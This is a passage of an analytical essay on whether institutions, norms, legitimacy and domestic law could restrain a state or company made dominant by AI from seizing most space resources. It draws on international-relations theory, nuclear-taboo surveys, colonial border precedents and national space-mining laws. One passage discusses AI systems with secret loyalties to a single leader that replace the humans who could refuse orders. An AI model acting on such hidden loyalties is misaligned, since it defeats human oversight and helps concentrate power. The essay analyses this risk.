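A state that wins such a war receives what Ikenberry calls a "windfall" of power. It can dominate the other states, go home and leave them to their quarrels, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept. To build that order, it has to calm their fears of domination and abandonment, which it can do by joining institutions that limit how it uses its power. In return, the weaker states commit themselves to an order that suits the winner. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which parties accept losing an election because there are limits on what the winners can do to them before the next one.

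His main example is the United States after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 it led in creating the IMF, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan, when no one could have forced it to join them. It tried to bind other countries more tightly than itself, but it accepted some limits.

Ikenberry expects a larger gap in power to make such bargains easier, though the commitment problem would suggest nearly the opposite. A very strong state can give up more in the short term, and weak states have more reason to want its promises. He also expects democracies to make more credible promises, because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials.

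The evidence for Ikenberry's theory is limited. He examines three settlements, and only 1945 fits well. He blames the limits of the 1815 settlement largely on the lack of democracies, and the failure of 1919 on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and other accidents. The Soviet threat also held the Western allies together after 1945, so he emphasises what happened after it ended. In the 1990s the United States led its nearest rival by more than any leading state had in three centuries, yet its allies stayed. Waltz attributes NATO's survival to American interests, and his account also fits these facts. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, calls Ikenberry's book a "hugely successful first step" but is sceptical of its central idea, that institutions such as NATO bind powerful states.

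Even if Ikenberry is right about 1945, the winner's reasons for restraint might not apply to an actor made powerful by AI. One of those reasons is that willing partners are cheaper to manage than unwilling ones. To use invented numbers, suppose a winner could take benefits worth 100 a year by force but would have to spend 40 on policing, while a shared order would bring it 70 and cost 5 to run. It would choose the shared order, which leaves it with 65 instead of 60. If AI cut the cost of policing below 35, it would gain more by force. In most of space there is nobody to police, so holding territory there might be cheap from the start.

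The leading actor in an AI transition might also have less reason to agree to rules early. In 1945 American leaders could expect Europe to recover and their own lead to shrink, so it made sense to secure favourable rules while they could. If growth speeds up as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, the leading actor could expect its advantage to widen and would do better to wait.

### How often international organisations die

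International organisations disappear more often than political scientists long assumed. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about a fifth ended within ten years of their founding. Yet 11 of the 24 organisations that governments founded before 1900 were still working in 2015.

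Of the 218 organisations that ended, 101 merged with another body or had a successor take over their work, as when the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. But some of the survivors do very little. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped meeting in 1994 and did not resume until 2012.

International organisations tend to die more often when power shifts quickly. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, compared periods of rapid change in the relative power of the major states with calmer ones. In 1914–23, 1939–49 and 1989–98, between 18% and 35% of organisations died per decade. In most of the calm periods the rate was 8% or less, although it reached 19% in the early 1950s. Wars and the end of empires also disrupted these organisations in other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of power. They do suggest that institutional inertia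 is weakest during rapid shifts in power, which is when a space agreement would need it most.

Technical bodies were more likely to survive than other international organisations. Between 1939 and 1949, 16% of them ceased to exist, compared with 38% of the rest. Technical bodies handle matters such as postal services and weights and measures, where a state that abandons a common standard immediately harms itself. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865 for the telegraph, survived both world wars and now coordinates the radio frequencies and orbits that satellites use. The parts of a space agreement that prevent collisions and interference would probably last longer than the parts that limit what anyone may take, because even a dominant actor would not want its satellites hit.

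Organisations with more members also lasted longer. In the first study, ten extra members were associated with a roughly 27% lower risk of death, other features being equal, though successful organisations may attract more members. The results on age are mixed. During the 1939–49 upheaval, 55% of organisations less than ten years old died, twice the overall rate, but in 1989–98 young organisations did better than average. An institution created shortly before the AI transition would still be young when the transition put it under strain. The Outer Space Treaty is almost sixty years old, but the data exclude it because it has no secretariat of its own.

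The European Commission of the Danube, which kept the river open to shipping, had its own ships, courts and tolls, but it could not survive once a hostile great power controlled the river. Founded in 1856, it got through a near-bankruptcy in 1866 by issuing bonds, and it survived the First World War. Germany stopped cooperating in 1936. In 1948 the Soviet Union, which by then controlled the votes of all but one of the states along the river, refused to restore free navigation under the old commission. The similar commission for the Rhine, where the Western allies were in charge, still operates today.

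The Bank for International Settlements survived the hostility of the world's strongest country. It handled Germany's reparations after the First World War and later did business that helped the Nazis. In 1944, at American urging, the conference that created the IMF called for the bank's liquidation. But European central bankers found it useful and lobbied for it, and it funded itself. In 1948 it agreed to return looted gold, and the United States stopped pushing for its liquidation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suspects that financial independence protects organisations in general. It probably also helped that the United States had little to gain from closing the bank, whereas a powerful actor would have much to gain from overturning a limit on mining the asteroid belt.

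### When the strongest member walks out

In 2025 and 2026 the United States turned against parts of the international system it had done much to build. In 2025 it raised tariffs far above the limits it had accepted in the World Trade Organization, whose appeals court it had already disabled by blocking the appointment of judges. In January 2026 it left the World Health Organization, a year after giving notice, and President Trump ordered his government to withdraw from 66 other international organisations.

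The other members mostly carried on. They adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 without the United States. Few copied US tariffs, and the WTO estimated that about 72% of world goods trade still took place on its standard terms, down from about 80%. Some members had set up their own substitute for the WTO's appeals court.

This is roughly what Keohane would predict, because the remaining countries still needed one another. It is less encouraging for space, where an early agreement would be meant mainly to restrain the strongest actor. If that actor took most of the Solar System while everyone else kept to the rules, the agreement would have survived but failed at its main purpose.

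A strong state can also stay in an institution and get its rules changed. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, complaining that the Union's rates favoured Chinese sellers. The following year the members agreed to let the United States set its own rates for incoming parcels, and it stayed. A space regime might last in the same way, by changing its rules to meet its most powerful member's demands.

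### Would the winner still need anyone?

Institutionalists expect a strong state to comply with shared rules because it wants trade, information or consent from others. An actor with automated labour might need less of each.

The leading AI countries currently rely on trade. American companies design the most advanced chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using machines from the Netherlands. If robots could build the whole supply chain at home, that dependence would end. In economic theory, even a country that is better at everything gains from trade, but the gain is limited by what its partner has to sell. In Forethought's example of the United States and China, everything the loser had left would add only 0.01% to the winner's holdings.

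The need for information might last longer. A winner would still want to know whether a much weaker rival was building a dangerous weapon, and it might find out more reliably through an inspection regime than by spying. But it would have less reason to let others inspect it in return. In Keohane's account, governments learn how far to trust each other through everyday contact between their officials, and the winner would lose that contact if AI systems replaced its diplomats and civil servants. Outsiders might learn as much or more by examining the AI systems, but only if the winner allowed it.

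Other actors' consent matters to the stronger side as long as they can harm it. A rival with nuclear weapons can make hostility very damaging for the stronger side, even if the rival's economy is far smaller. In the repeated game, this keeps the stronger side's payoff from mutual hostility ($P$) well below its payoff from cooperation ($R$). If AI gave the stronger side a reliable defence against those weapons, $P$ would rise sharply. A purely economic lead would have the same effect if the rival could not credibly threaten to use its weapons over an asteroid.

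The institutionalist case is much stronger if the actor that AI makes powerful is a coalition. The coalition's members would need one another's chips, data or political support, and each could punish the others by withholding its own. A space regime among such members could work much as Keohane describes, at least until one of them no longer needed the others.

### A slow transition and a fast one

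In a slow transition, states could adjust a space regime as power shifted. Keohane found that regimes tend to evolve because members would rather amend an imperfect one than start again. The stronger side could ask for better terms every few years, and the weaker side could grant them while its cooperation still had value. A new institution would also have time to gain members and prove useful.

In a fast transition, the stronger side's payoff from hostility could pass the critical level before the parties had arranged to meet. Inertia might still help a little. Keohane expected a long lag between the decline of American power and the decay of the regimes it had built. If officials and companies kept following the old space rules out of habit for even five years, that could cover much of the period in which actors first stake their claims.

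Regimes last partly because negotiating new ones is slow and expensive, but AI might remove that obstacle. If AI systems could draft a treaty, model its effects and bargain over it within days, an existing agreement would lose much of its advantage over the alternatives. Renegotiation might produce better rules, but the stronger side would have more power over their terms than it had when it signed the old ones.

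A slow transition doesn't guarantee cooperation either, if everyone can see where it leads. Suppose both sides knew that from 2040 the stronger one would do as well with hostility as with the deal. They would expect no cooperation in 2040, so neither would have anything to lose by cheating in 2039. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so in theory the deal collapses at once. In experiments, however, people often cooperate until close to the end of games with a known end, and with AI nobody knows the date. That uncertainty makes an early agreement easier to keep, at least until one side becomes confident that it has won.

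## Can shared norms and legitimacy restrain a stronger party?

Norms can restrain a stronger party as long as it still depends on people who accept those norms. In the repeated game, both sides know exactly what counts as breaking the deal, but real governments first have to settle on one rule out of many. Once each government expects the others to follow that rule, it can last a long time without an enforcer.

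### Settling on a rule

To study how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other, the economist Thomas Schelling asked 40 people to imagine dividing $100 with a partner, as he describes in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Each partner secretly writes down a claim. If the two claims add up to $100 or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Of the 40 people, 36 claimed $50.

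Self-interest alone doesn't explain that choice. A player who expects the other to claim $70 does best by claiming $30, because claiming $31 would leave both with nothing and claiming $29 would give up a dollar. Any split of the whole sum, such as 70–30, would therefore hold if both players expected it. People choose $50 because it stands out. Schelling called this a focal point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to expect it.

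Conventions last for the same reason. A driver gains nothing by switching to the other side of the road alone. But a bad convention can last too. If both of Schelling's players claim the full $100, both get nothing, yet neither can do better by changing only their own claim. Similarly, a custom of grabbing whatever one can reach might persist in space even if everyone disliked the results.

Several rules for space could become focal points, and they would treat the leading powers very differently:

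| Rule | What the United States and China would get | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Non-appropriation | No territory | Whether mining counts |
| Equal shares per state | About 0.5% each | Who counts as a state |
| Equal shares per person | About 4% and 17% | Who counts as a person |
| First possession | Whatever each reached first | How much one landing claims |

Non-appropriation has the advantage that nearly every important country has already accepted it. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, a forum post, argues that a blunt rule such as "shut it all down" can be a focal point but a version with conditions can't, because interested parties will adjust the conditions to suit themselves. By that standard, "nobody may own any part of space" is a good candidate for a focal point, and an exception for mining makes it a worse one. O'Brien, in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool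 resource?*, reads Article II of the Outer Space Treaty as ruling out any act of exclusion, even a safety zone around a lunar base. Governments that have signed the Artemis Accords evidently disagree, since the Accords provide for such zones.

Dividing something into equal shares requires a choice between counting states and counting people. A small state like Tuvalu would favour counting states, while a populous one like India would favour counting people. First possession requires neither a population count nor a negotiation, and it favours whoever is ahead, so it may well prevail if nobody agrees on another rule. 80,000 Hours worries that competition to land the first people on Mars, or to build the first permanent structures on the Moon, could establish uncooperative norms that last far into the future.

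An early agreement without legal force could still single out one of these rules. Schelling describes a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. The bystander has no authority, but drivers obey because following any clear signal is better than staying stuck. The legal scholars Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler tested this idea in 2005 with a laboratory game in which two players did badly if neither gave way. Players tended to follow a suggested outcome even when they knew a spinner had picked it.

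Forethought hopes for something similar in space. Public discussion of large-scale resource use could set a default for later negotiations, and today's small-scale uses could follow norms that would still work well at a much larger scale. This can succeed only if each government knows the rule and knows that the others know it, so a prominent declaration might be more effective than an obscure treaty.

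### The nuclear taboo

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although many American leaders in the 1950s expected such weapons to become ordinary. Lieutenant General James Gavin wrote in 1958 that they would "become conventional", partly because they were cheap and easy to handle.

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons partly to a norm, a shared expectation about right and wrong behaviour. A taboo is an especially strong norm that people follow almost without thinking, and they expect awful consequences if anyone breaks it. She argues that nobody can explain the whole pattern of non-use without the taboo, but doesn't claim that it explains most of the restraint.

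The usual rival explanation is deterrence, the fear that the other side will strike back. Tannenwald accepts that deterrence explains why the superpowers didn't attack each other after the late 1950s, when the United States became vulnerable to Soviet weapons. But the United States also didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea, in Vietnam or in the 1991 war against Iraq, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them, although none of those opponents had nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear states that attacked nuclear ones, as Argentina did when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, may also have been counting on the taboo.

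Realists can point to other practical obstacles, such as a shortage of bombs and aircraft or worries about the long-term consequences. These matter most for 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. That monopoly is the closest case on record to a decisive lead in weapons, and the United States did not use it to impose its will on the Soviet Union. However, it had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe, so the American lead was far from decisive.

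The origins of the taboo are more encouraging for people who want early rules. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) shows that the United States opposed the taboo at first because it wanted the freedom to rely on nuclear weapons. Protest movements, the United Nations and states without the bomb promoted the norm anyway, and a tentative taboo had emerged before the superpowers reached a stalemate in the 1960s. Weak parties can therefore build a norm that the strongest one doesn't want. Tannenwald adds that focal points have to be created. Campaigners had to establish the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, then defend it as engineers designed smaller bombs.

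Campaigners for a space norm might have only a few years to establish it, while the taboo against using nuclear weapons took more than a decade to form. They would also have less moral feeling to draw on, because taking an asteroid kills nobody, whereas the anti-nuclear movement could appeal to an old belief that killing innocent people is wrong.

A norm can also distract from other harmful conduct. Tannenwald suggests that the nuclear taboo may have shielded non-nuclear weapons from criticism. A strong norm against planting flags on other worlds might likewise make large-scale mining look harmless.

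### What survey experiments found

Tannenwald studied leaders, while Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested whether ordinary Americans share the taboo. Participants read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria, and chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike that would kill about the same number of civilians. About 19% preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90% chance of success. That share rose to about 39% when the conventional strike's chance was 70%, and to about 51% when it was 45%. A real taboo should not weaken this much because the conventional strike is less likely to succeed.

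Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested support for an attack that was much harder to justify morally. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship and the United States goes to war. The president can order an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange about the experiment, they report that 56% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to an invasion. Support was only 11 percentage points higher, at 67%, for a conventional bombing that would kill as many.

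Slightly fewer than half of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when it would kill 2 million civilians, but 60% would have approved of it if the president had ordered it, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Another version of the scenario offered a diplomatic deal that let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a purely spiritual figure. In that version, 41.1% chose the deal and 40.3% chose the bomb, according to Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017).

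A larger follow-up, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), found more restraint. It surveyed 2,957 Americans in 2024 using versions of the Iran scenario. Support for the strike that would kill 100,000 people rose from 14% when the scenario mentioned no American deaths to 50% when 40,000 Americans would die in the invasion. Overall, participants chose to continue the ground war about 70% of the time. They came from an online panel with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the lower support for the strike may not mean that opinion has changed since 2015.

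The same study found that people accept a breach more readily when a worse one is also an option. Among participants who at first saw only the 2-million-death strike, 28% chose it. Once they could also choose the 100,000-death strike, 40% chose one of the two. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". A government that wanted half of the asteroid belt might gain support in the same way by first proposing to claim all of it.

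*Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that Americans aren't unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. In every country, a majority or near majority would support nuclear use if it worked better than the alternatives. Britons were the least willing and Israelis the most, and support fell as civilian deaths rose.

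The surveys are limited evidence of what governments would do. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that the fictional generals in the Iran scenario gave no opinion, whereas in a real crisis many prominent people would probably object. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that this research has theoretical problems that make it a poor guide to why states have refrained from using nuclear weapons. Studies also find, according to Rodriguez and Herzog, that the same Western publics that back nuclear strikes want to abolish nuclear arsenals.

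Still, public opinion seems to influence officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and British and American government employees. They were more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a non-nuclear country if they believed the public approved.

Why people oppose nuclear use may matter more for space than how many do. Press and colleagues found that Americans who opposed it mainly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies. In a 2025 study, Sagan and Valentino showed people arguments for and against nuclear use. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that the warning about precedent reduced support for nuclear use even after people heard the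 counterarguments, while moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects. But a precedent is frightening only if someone else might one day be able to follow it, so citizens of a country with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to worry about setting one.

### Borders that nobody chose

Colonial borders are a better parallel for dividing space because they show how a fairly arbitrary line can last. When Spain's American colonies became independent in the early 19th century, most of the new republics agreed to keep the boundaries of the old Spanish provinces. Lawyers call this rule *uti possidetis*, Latin for "as you possess". The rule also left no land unclaimed, which gave European powers less excuse to return.

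The rule didn't prevent every war. A focal point helps only if people can tell where it is, but Spanish officials had mapped the deserts and jungles poorly, and each side could find an old document that favoured it. In the 1930s Bolivia and Paraguay fought over the Chaco, a dry and thinly populated plain where both expected to find oil, and around 100,000 people died.

African governments faced the same choice in the 1960s. Europeans had drawn most of the continent's borders with little regard for the people who lived there, and many African leaders had denounced those borders. But almost every new state contained groups with relatives across a border, so a government that reopened one frontier risked claims on its own territory. At Cairo in 1964, members of the Organisation of African Unity pledged to respect "the borders existing on their achievement of national independence". Morocco and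 Somalia, which both wanted more territory, rejected the resolution.

No court or army enforced the pledge, yet most of the borders have survived. When Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977 to take the Ogaden, a region where many Somalis lived, few African governments supported the invasion. But the norm alone didn't save Ethiopia, which needed Soviet arms and Cuban troops to drive out the Somali army.

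Burkina Faso and Mali fought briefly over a strip of border land in December 1985, while they were waiting for a panel of the International Court of Justice to decide who owned it. By then the informal rule of *uti possidetis* had become something close to law, and the panel's 1986 judgment described it as a general principle that applies wherever countries become independent. The rule was meant to stop new states from fighting over frontiers once the colonial power left. The panel divided the strip roughly in half, and both countries accepted the result.

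African governments kept to the rule in the Cairo resolution largely because any of them could have faced territorial claims without it. An actor with nothing to fear from others' claims would not have that reason. But the resolution is a good model for the period before any actor reaches that position, when every government still has something to lose from a scramble.

### Conquest since 1945

The wider norm against taking another state's territory by force binds strong states as well as weak ones, at least in principle. The political scientist Mark Zacher measured its effects in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001). About 80% of wars over territory between 1648 and 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30% after 1945.

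Nuclear weapons, American power and the declining economic value of farmland could account for some of that change. Zacher himself credits both moral beliefs and self-interest, including the fear that border disputes might start another world war. Dan Altman argued in 2020 that conquest has mostly changed form rather than ended. States now seldom try to conquer a whole country, but they still seize small areas and hope nobody will go to war over them. In space, an actor could take a large share through a series of such small seizures.

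Russia openly broke the norm against taking territory by force when it annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022, despite having promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders. It still staged referendums and appealed to self-determination, which suggests that it cared what at least some others thought. In the UN General Assembly, 100 states voted in 2014 to affirm Ukraine's borders and 11 voted against. In 2022, 143 states voted to condemn the new annexations and five voted against.

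So the norm didn't stop a nuclear-armed state, but it helped Ukraine's supporters act together and kept most governments from recognising the conquest. Even these effects may not last. An American peace proposal of November 2025 would have treated Crimea and two of the other regions as Russian in practice. Recognition also matters less to an actor that doesn't need to sell, borrow against or insure what it has taken.

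### Obeying a rule because it seems right

People follow a focal point because they expect others to, and they can do so without thinking it fair. Legitimacy is a separate mechanism. In a 1999 article, the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguished three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that one ought to obey. He calls a rule legitimate for anyone who holds that belief. People who hold it need less watching and may keep obeying after the threats and rewards have gone.

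The lawyer Thomas Franck asked why powerful states so often obey rules that nobody can enforce against them. In one of his examples, from 1988, American officials learned that a ship was carrying Chinese missiles to Iran. The Defense Department wanted to intercept it because the missiles could threaten American ships in the Persian Gulf. The State Department objected that seizing it would violate the law of neutral shipping, and the United States let the ship pass.

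Franck thought people are more likely to obey a rule if its meaning is clear, it was adopted by an accepted procedure, it carries some ceremony, and it is applied consistently. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty does fairly well on procedure but worse on clarity, because it leaves open whether mining is allowed. Governments would also be applying it inconsistently if they let their own companies do what they forbade others to do.

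The missile ship case also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of legitimacy. The United States has the world's largest navy and benefits from free passage at sea, so it may have let the ship through out of self-interest. Hurd admits that nobody can observe motives directly. The best evidence would be a state following a rule against its own interests when nobody could punish it for breaking the rule, but such cases are rare.

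### Whose obedience the winner would still need

A rule's legitimacy can restrain a government that doesn't believe in the rule, because the people who carry out the government's orders may believe in it. *AI coöperation is more possible than you think* observes that states and large companies usually need some support from voters, shareholders and regulators, and that public opinion matters even in autocracies.

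Soldiers have sometimes decided the outcome by refusing orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners attempted a coup and ordered an assault on the Russian parliament. The elite unit chosen to lead the assault refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Protests by engineers have had less dramatic effects. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and the company let it expire. But in 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, so such protests may not have lasting effects.

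Allies might object sooner than a country's own citizens. According to a 1950 American policy document quoted in Schwartz (2024), the American public would rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but a larger share of people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. An actor that needed foreign bases or chip factories would have to take such doubts seriously.

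These people also face a coordination problem. An officer who refuses an order alone may go to prison, but is probably safe if everyone else refuses too. In a 1997 article, the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that a constitution can solve this problem by giving citizens a shared idea of which acts by a ruler they should all resist. An early space agreement could do the same for officials and engineers. If everyone knew that the agreement forbade claiming territory, they could all recognise an order to claim some as one to refuse.

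To see how much this depends on numbers, suppose that a breach needs 20 key people and each has a 95% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If AI systems replaced all but three of those people, the chance would rise to $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$. Real decisions aren't independent, because people copy one another and a leader can choose loyal subordinates or dismiss those who hesitate. Even so, replacing people with AI systems leaves fewer who can refuse.

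Forethought describes how AI systems could be loyal to one leader instead of to an institution, or could have secret loyalties that nobody else detects. A leader with such systems might need hardly any human soldiers, officials or engineers. Voters would have a say only if the leader still respected elections, and legal checks that depend on human officials would weaken. This would mostly remove the mechanism through which legitimacy has usually worked, unless the AI systems had some reason to refuse orders.

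### If the weaker side can do no harm

Focal points coordinate parties who would all lose from a clash. In Schelling's game, both players get nothing if their claims are incompatible, so each cares what the other expects. A party with a decisive strategic advantage would not lose from a clash, so it lacks this reason to care what weaker parties expect.

Suppose that if the claims clash, the stronger player gets $d$ dollars anyway and the weaker one gets nothing. The stronger player will accept a share $x$ of the $100 only if

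$$x \geq d$$

An even split can still hold when $d$ is 40, and the norm behind it looks as strong as ever. But at 60 the stronger player would rather force a clash, so an even split fails however obvious or fair everyone thinks it is. A rule that gave the stronger side 90% would hold until $d$ passed 90. When $d$ reaches 100, no rule that leaves anything for the weaker side can hold on expectations alone. A focal point can only select among the splits that both sides already prefer to a clash.

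A strong objection to relying on norms is that they restrain only parties that are themselves vulnerable, and the evidence mostly supports it. African governments respected one another's borders because all of them were vulnerable. Americans who oppose using nuclear weapons mainly fear that others would then use them too. The best counterexample is American restraint during the years of its nuclear monopoly, but the Soviet Union could still do a great deal of harm then.

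A better reply is that the winner is itself a group. A victorious state has ministries, companies, regions and factions that must agree on how to divide what they have won. They could still hurt one another if they clashed, so they would need a rule, and an early agreement might supply the most obvious one.

Their rivalries could even protect the weaker members. If there are three factions and none is as strong as the other two combined, any two could throw out the third and take its share. But the stronger of the remaining two could then throw out the weaker, so the weaker has good reason to defend the third now. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin formalized this logic in a 2008 paper on how ruling groups form in countries without strong institutions. They found that some coalitions are stable even though no law protects their members.

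But this protects only factions with some power of their own. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming the coasts of Africa, including a duty to notify one another and to establish real authority there. The rules reduced the risk of war among Europeans, but no African ruler took part in making them. Factions within a winning country could likewise divide the Solar System fairly among themselves and leave everyone else out.

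Outsiders would do better if the rule easiest for insiders to adopt also covered outsiders. Non-appropriation might be such a rule, since a faction that feared its rivals' claims could defend the existing ban more easily than negotiate a new division. Equal shares per person might also appeal to factions that each claimed to speak for ordinary citizens, though they could decide to count only their own. First possession would give outsiders nothing. So if insiders are likely to need a ready-made rule, it matters which one is most familiar when they start looking.

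The reply is weaker when fewer people share in the victory. A single ruler with loyal AI systems would have nobody to bargain with, and neither would an AI system that ran as millions of copies with the same goals. One participant in the discussion of *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal* imagines a civilisation that has taken over its planet and is made up of countless agents, all aligned to a central superintelligence. It might think stealing was good because asking permission wastes resources, or never see stealing as a moral question.

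## Could domestic law hold a government or company that AI has strengthened?

Domestic law could hold such a government or company as long as it still needs judges, officials and soldiers who can refuse to help it break the law. But most space-resource laws that countries have passed so far protect a miner's right to keep what it digs up, so a government could fully obey today's statutes and still let a few companies take most of the Solar System.

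### What the mining laws grant

The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan were the first four countries with laws on space resources, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *Japan fourth country in the world to pass space resources law* (2021).

Congress passed the American law in 2015. The U.S. Code's *Space Resource Commercial Exploration and Utilization* (2023) allows a US citizen or company that recovers a space resource commercially to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it. The resource can be water, minerals or anything else that isn't alive. The right begins only once the miner has obtained the material, so it gives nobody title to an asteroid or to ice still in the ground. Congress also stated that it was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. The miner must respect US international obligations. The law mentions federal "authorization and continuing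 supervision" but creates no licence, and it left the President to recommend which agencies should supervise.

Luxembourg's law is more explicit about ownership and much stricter about permission. Under its first article, space resources "are capable of being owned". Nobody may explore or use them without written authorisation from the responsible ministers, according to the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017). An applicant must have its head office in Luxembourg, name its main shareholders and show that it can cover the mission's risks. An operator loses its authorisation if it doesn't use it within 36 months. Mining without authorisation can lead to up to five years in prison, and a court can order an operator to stop, with a penalty of up to €1 million for each day it continues.

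The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (46) of 2023* (2023) bars anyone from extracting space resources without a permit from the national space agency. The agency may refuse a permit in the public interest, but the chairman of its board can set up a committee to exempt an operator from needing one. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (204) of 2025 Regarding the Space Resources Regulations* (2025) gives authorised operators full property rights over what they extract and lets the agency decide which Emirati operators have priority. It replaced a resolution the cabinet had issued only two years earlier.

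Japan requires a space mining operator to get a licence from the Prime Minister, based on a plan that states where, how and for how long it will mine. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Promotion of Business Activities for Exploring and Developing Space* (2021) gives the operator ownership of whatever it mines under the plan once it takes possession of it. The government normally publishes each plan to help prevent disputes. The act also commits the government to work towards internationally harmonised rules and to review the law as technology and those rules develop.

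| Law | Permission the operator needs | Link to international obligations |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | Federal supervision, but no dedicated licence | Ownership must accord with them |
| Luxembourg, 2017 | Ministers' written authorisation | Operator must comply with them |
| United Arab Emirates, 2023 and 2025 | Space agency permit | Operator must not endanger the state's compliance |
| Japan, 2021 | Prime Minister's licence | Officials must not hinder treaties or unjustly harm other states' interests |

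The last column is useful to anyone who wants an early agreement, because if these countries joined a treaty that limited extraction, the limit could affect mining rights under their existing laws, perhaps without any amendment. But the limit would apply to miners only while the treaty bound their state, so a state could free them by withdrawing.

None of the four laws requires miners to share proceeds with other countries or limits how much one operator may take. Japan Press Weekly (2021) reports that a Communist lawmaker, Tamura Tomoko, objected to letting companies claim ownership before any international rules existed. Leon, in *Mining for Meaning*, sees much tension between the American grant of property rights and the Outer Space Treaty. Luxembourg's government had to amend its draft law after the Council of State, which reviews bills, gave a negative opinion, according to The Space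 Review's *Luxembourg's law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship with international framework*.

### What Washington has done since 2025

American agencies license launches, radio frequencies and private Earth-imaging satellites. No agency clearly has authority over a factory in orbit or a mine on the Moon. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) describes a decade of failed attempts to assign that authority. The Obama administration wanted to give it to the Department of Transportation, while Republicans in Congress preferred the Department of Commerce. A bill nearly passed in 2018, and another effort stalled in 2023.

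In August 2025 President Trump's order *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (Federal Register, 2025) told the Department of Commerce to propose a way of authorising such missions. The department came up with a voluntary certificate. Officials presume approval and generally have 120 days to decide, according to Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026). They can refuse only on listed grounds, such as a breach of international obligations that the company can't remedy. The Office of Space Commerce chose the first four participants in November 2026, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page.

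Companies can choose whether to apply for a certificate. The office's director told Congress that fully closing the gap may require powers his office doesn't have, and Mondaq's *Cleared for Launch* adds that the department appears to have bypassed the normal rulemaking procedure. This is weak supervision for companies that might one day run most of the industry in the Solar System.

A scheme based on presidential orders is also easy to undo. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (White House, 2025), which revoked an order President Biden had issued in 2021. It calls for Americans to return to the Moon by 2028 and for the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030. It doesn't address who would own what they found there, and like most such orders it creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

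Congress has moved in the same direction, though more slowly. In March 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved a NASA bill that calls for a permanently crewed Moon base capable of industrial operations, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026). The committee argued that the leading nation in space will "define international norms". A House committee had approved a very different version in February. Another bill would require a report on whether to set up an institute for space resources, according to the AIP's *Space Resources Institute Act of 2025* (2025) page. Most of this activity is meant to help American companies move faster.

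### How a law becomes hard to change

Entrenching a law means making it harder to change than ordinary law, by legal or political means. The strongest legal form is usually a constitution. Amending the US Constitution normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Thirteen states can therefore block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest contain less than 5% of the population. A constitutional limit on space claims would be very hard to repeal, but it would be just as hard to adopt. The US last ratified an amendment in 1992.

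Legislators sometimes try to get the same effect with an ordinary statute, but this rarely works. In 2011 the British Parliament required a two-thirds vote in the House of Commons for most early elections. When the government couldn't get two-thirds in 2019, Parliament called the election anyway with a short act passed by simple majority. A supermajority rule holds only if the legislature can't repeal it by an ordinary vote and independent judges will strike down a law that ignores it.

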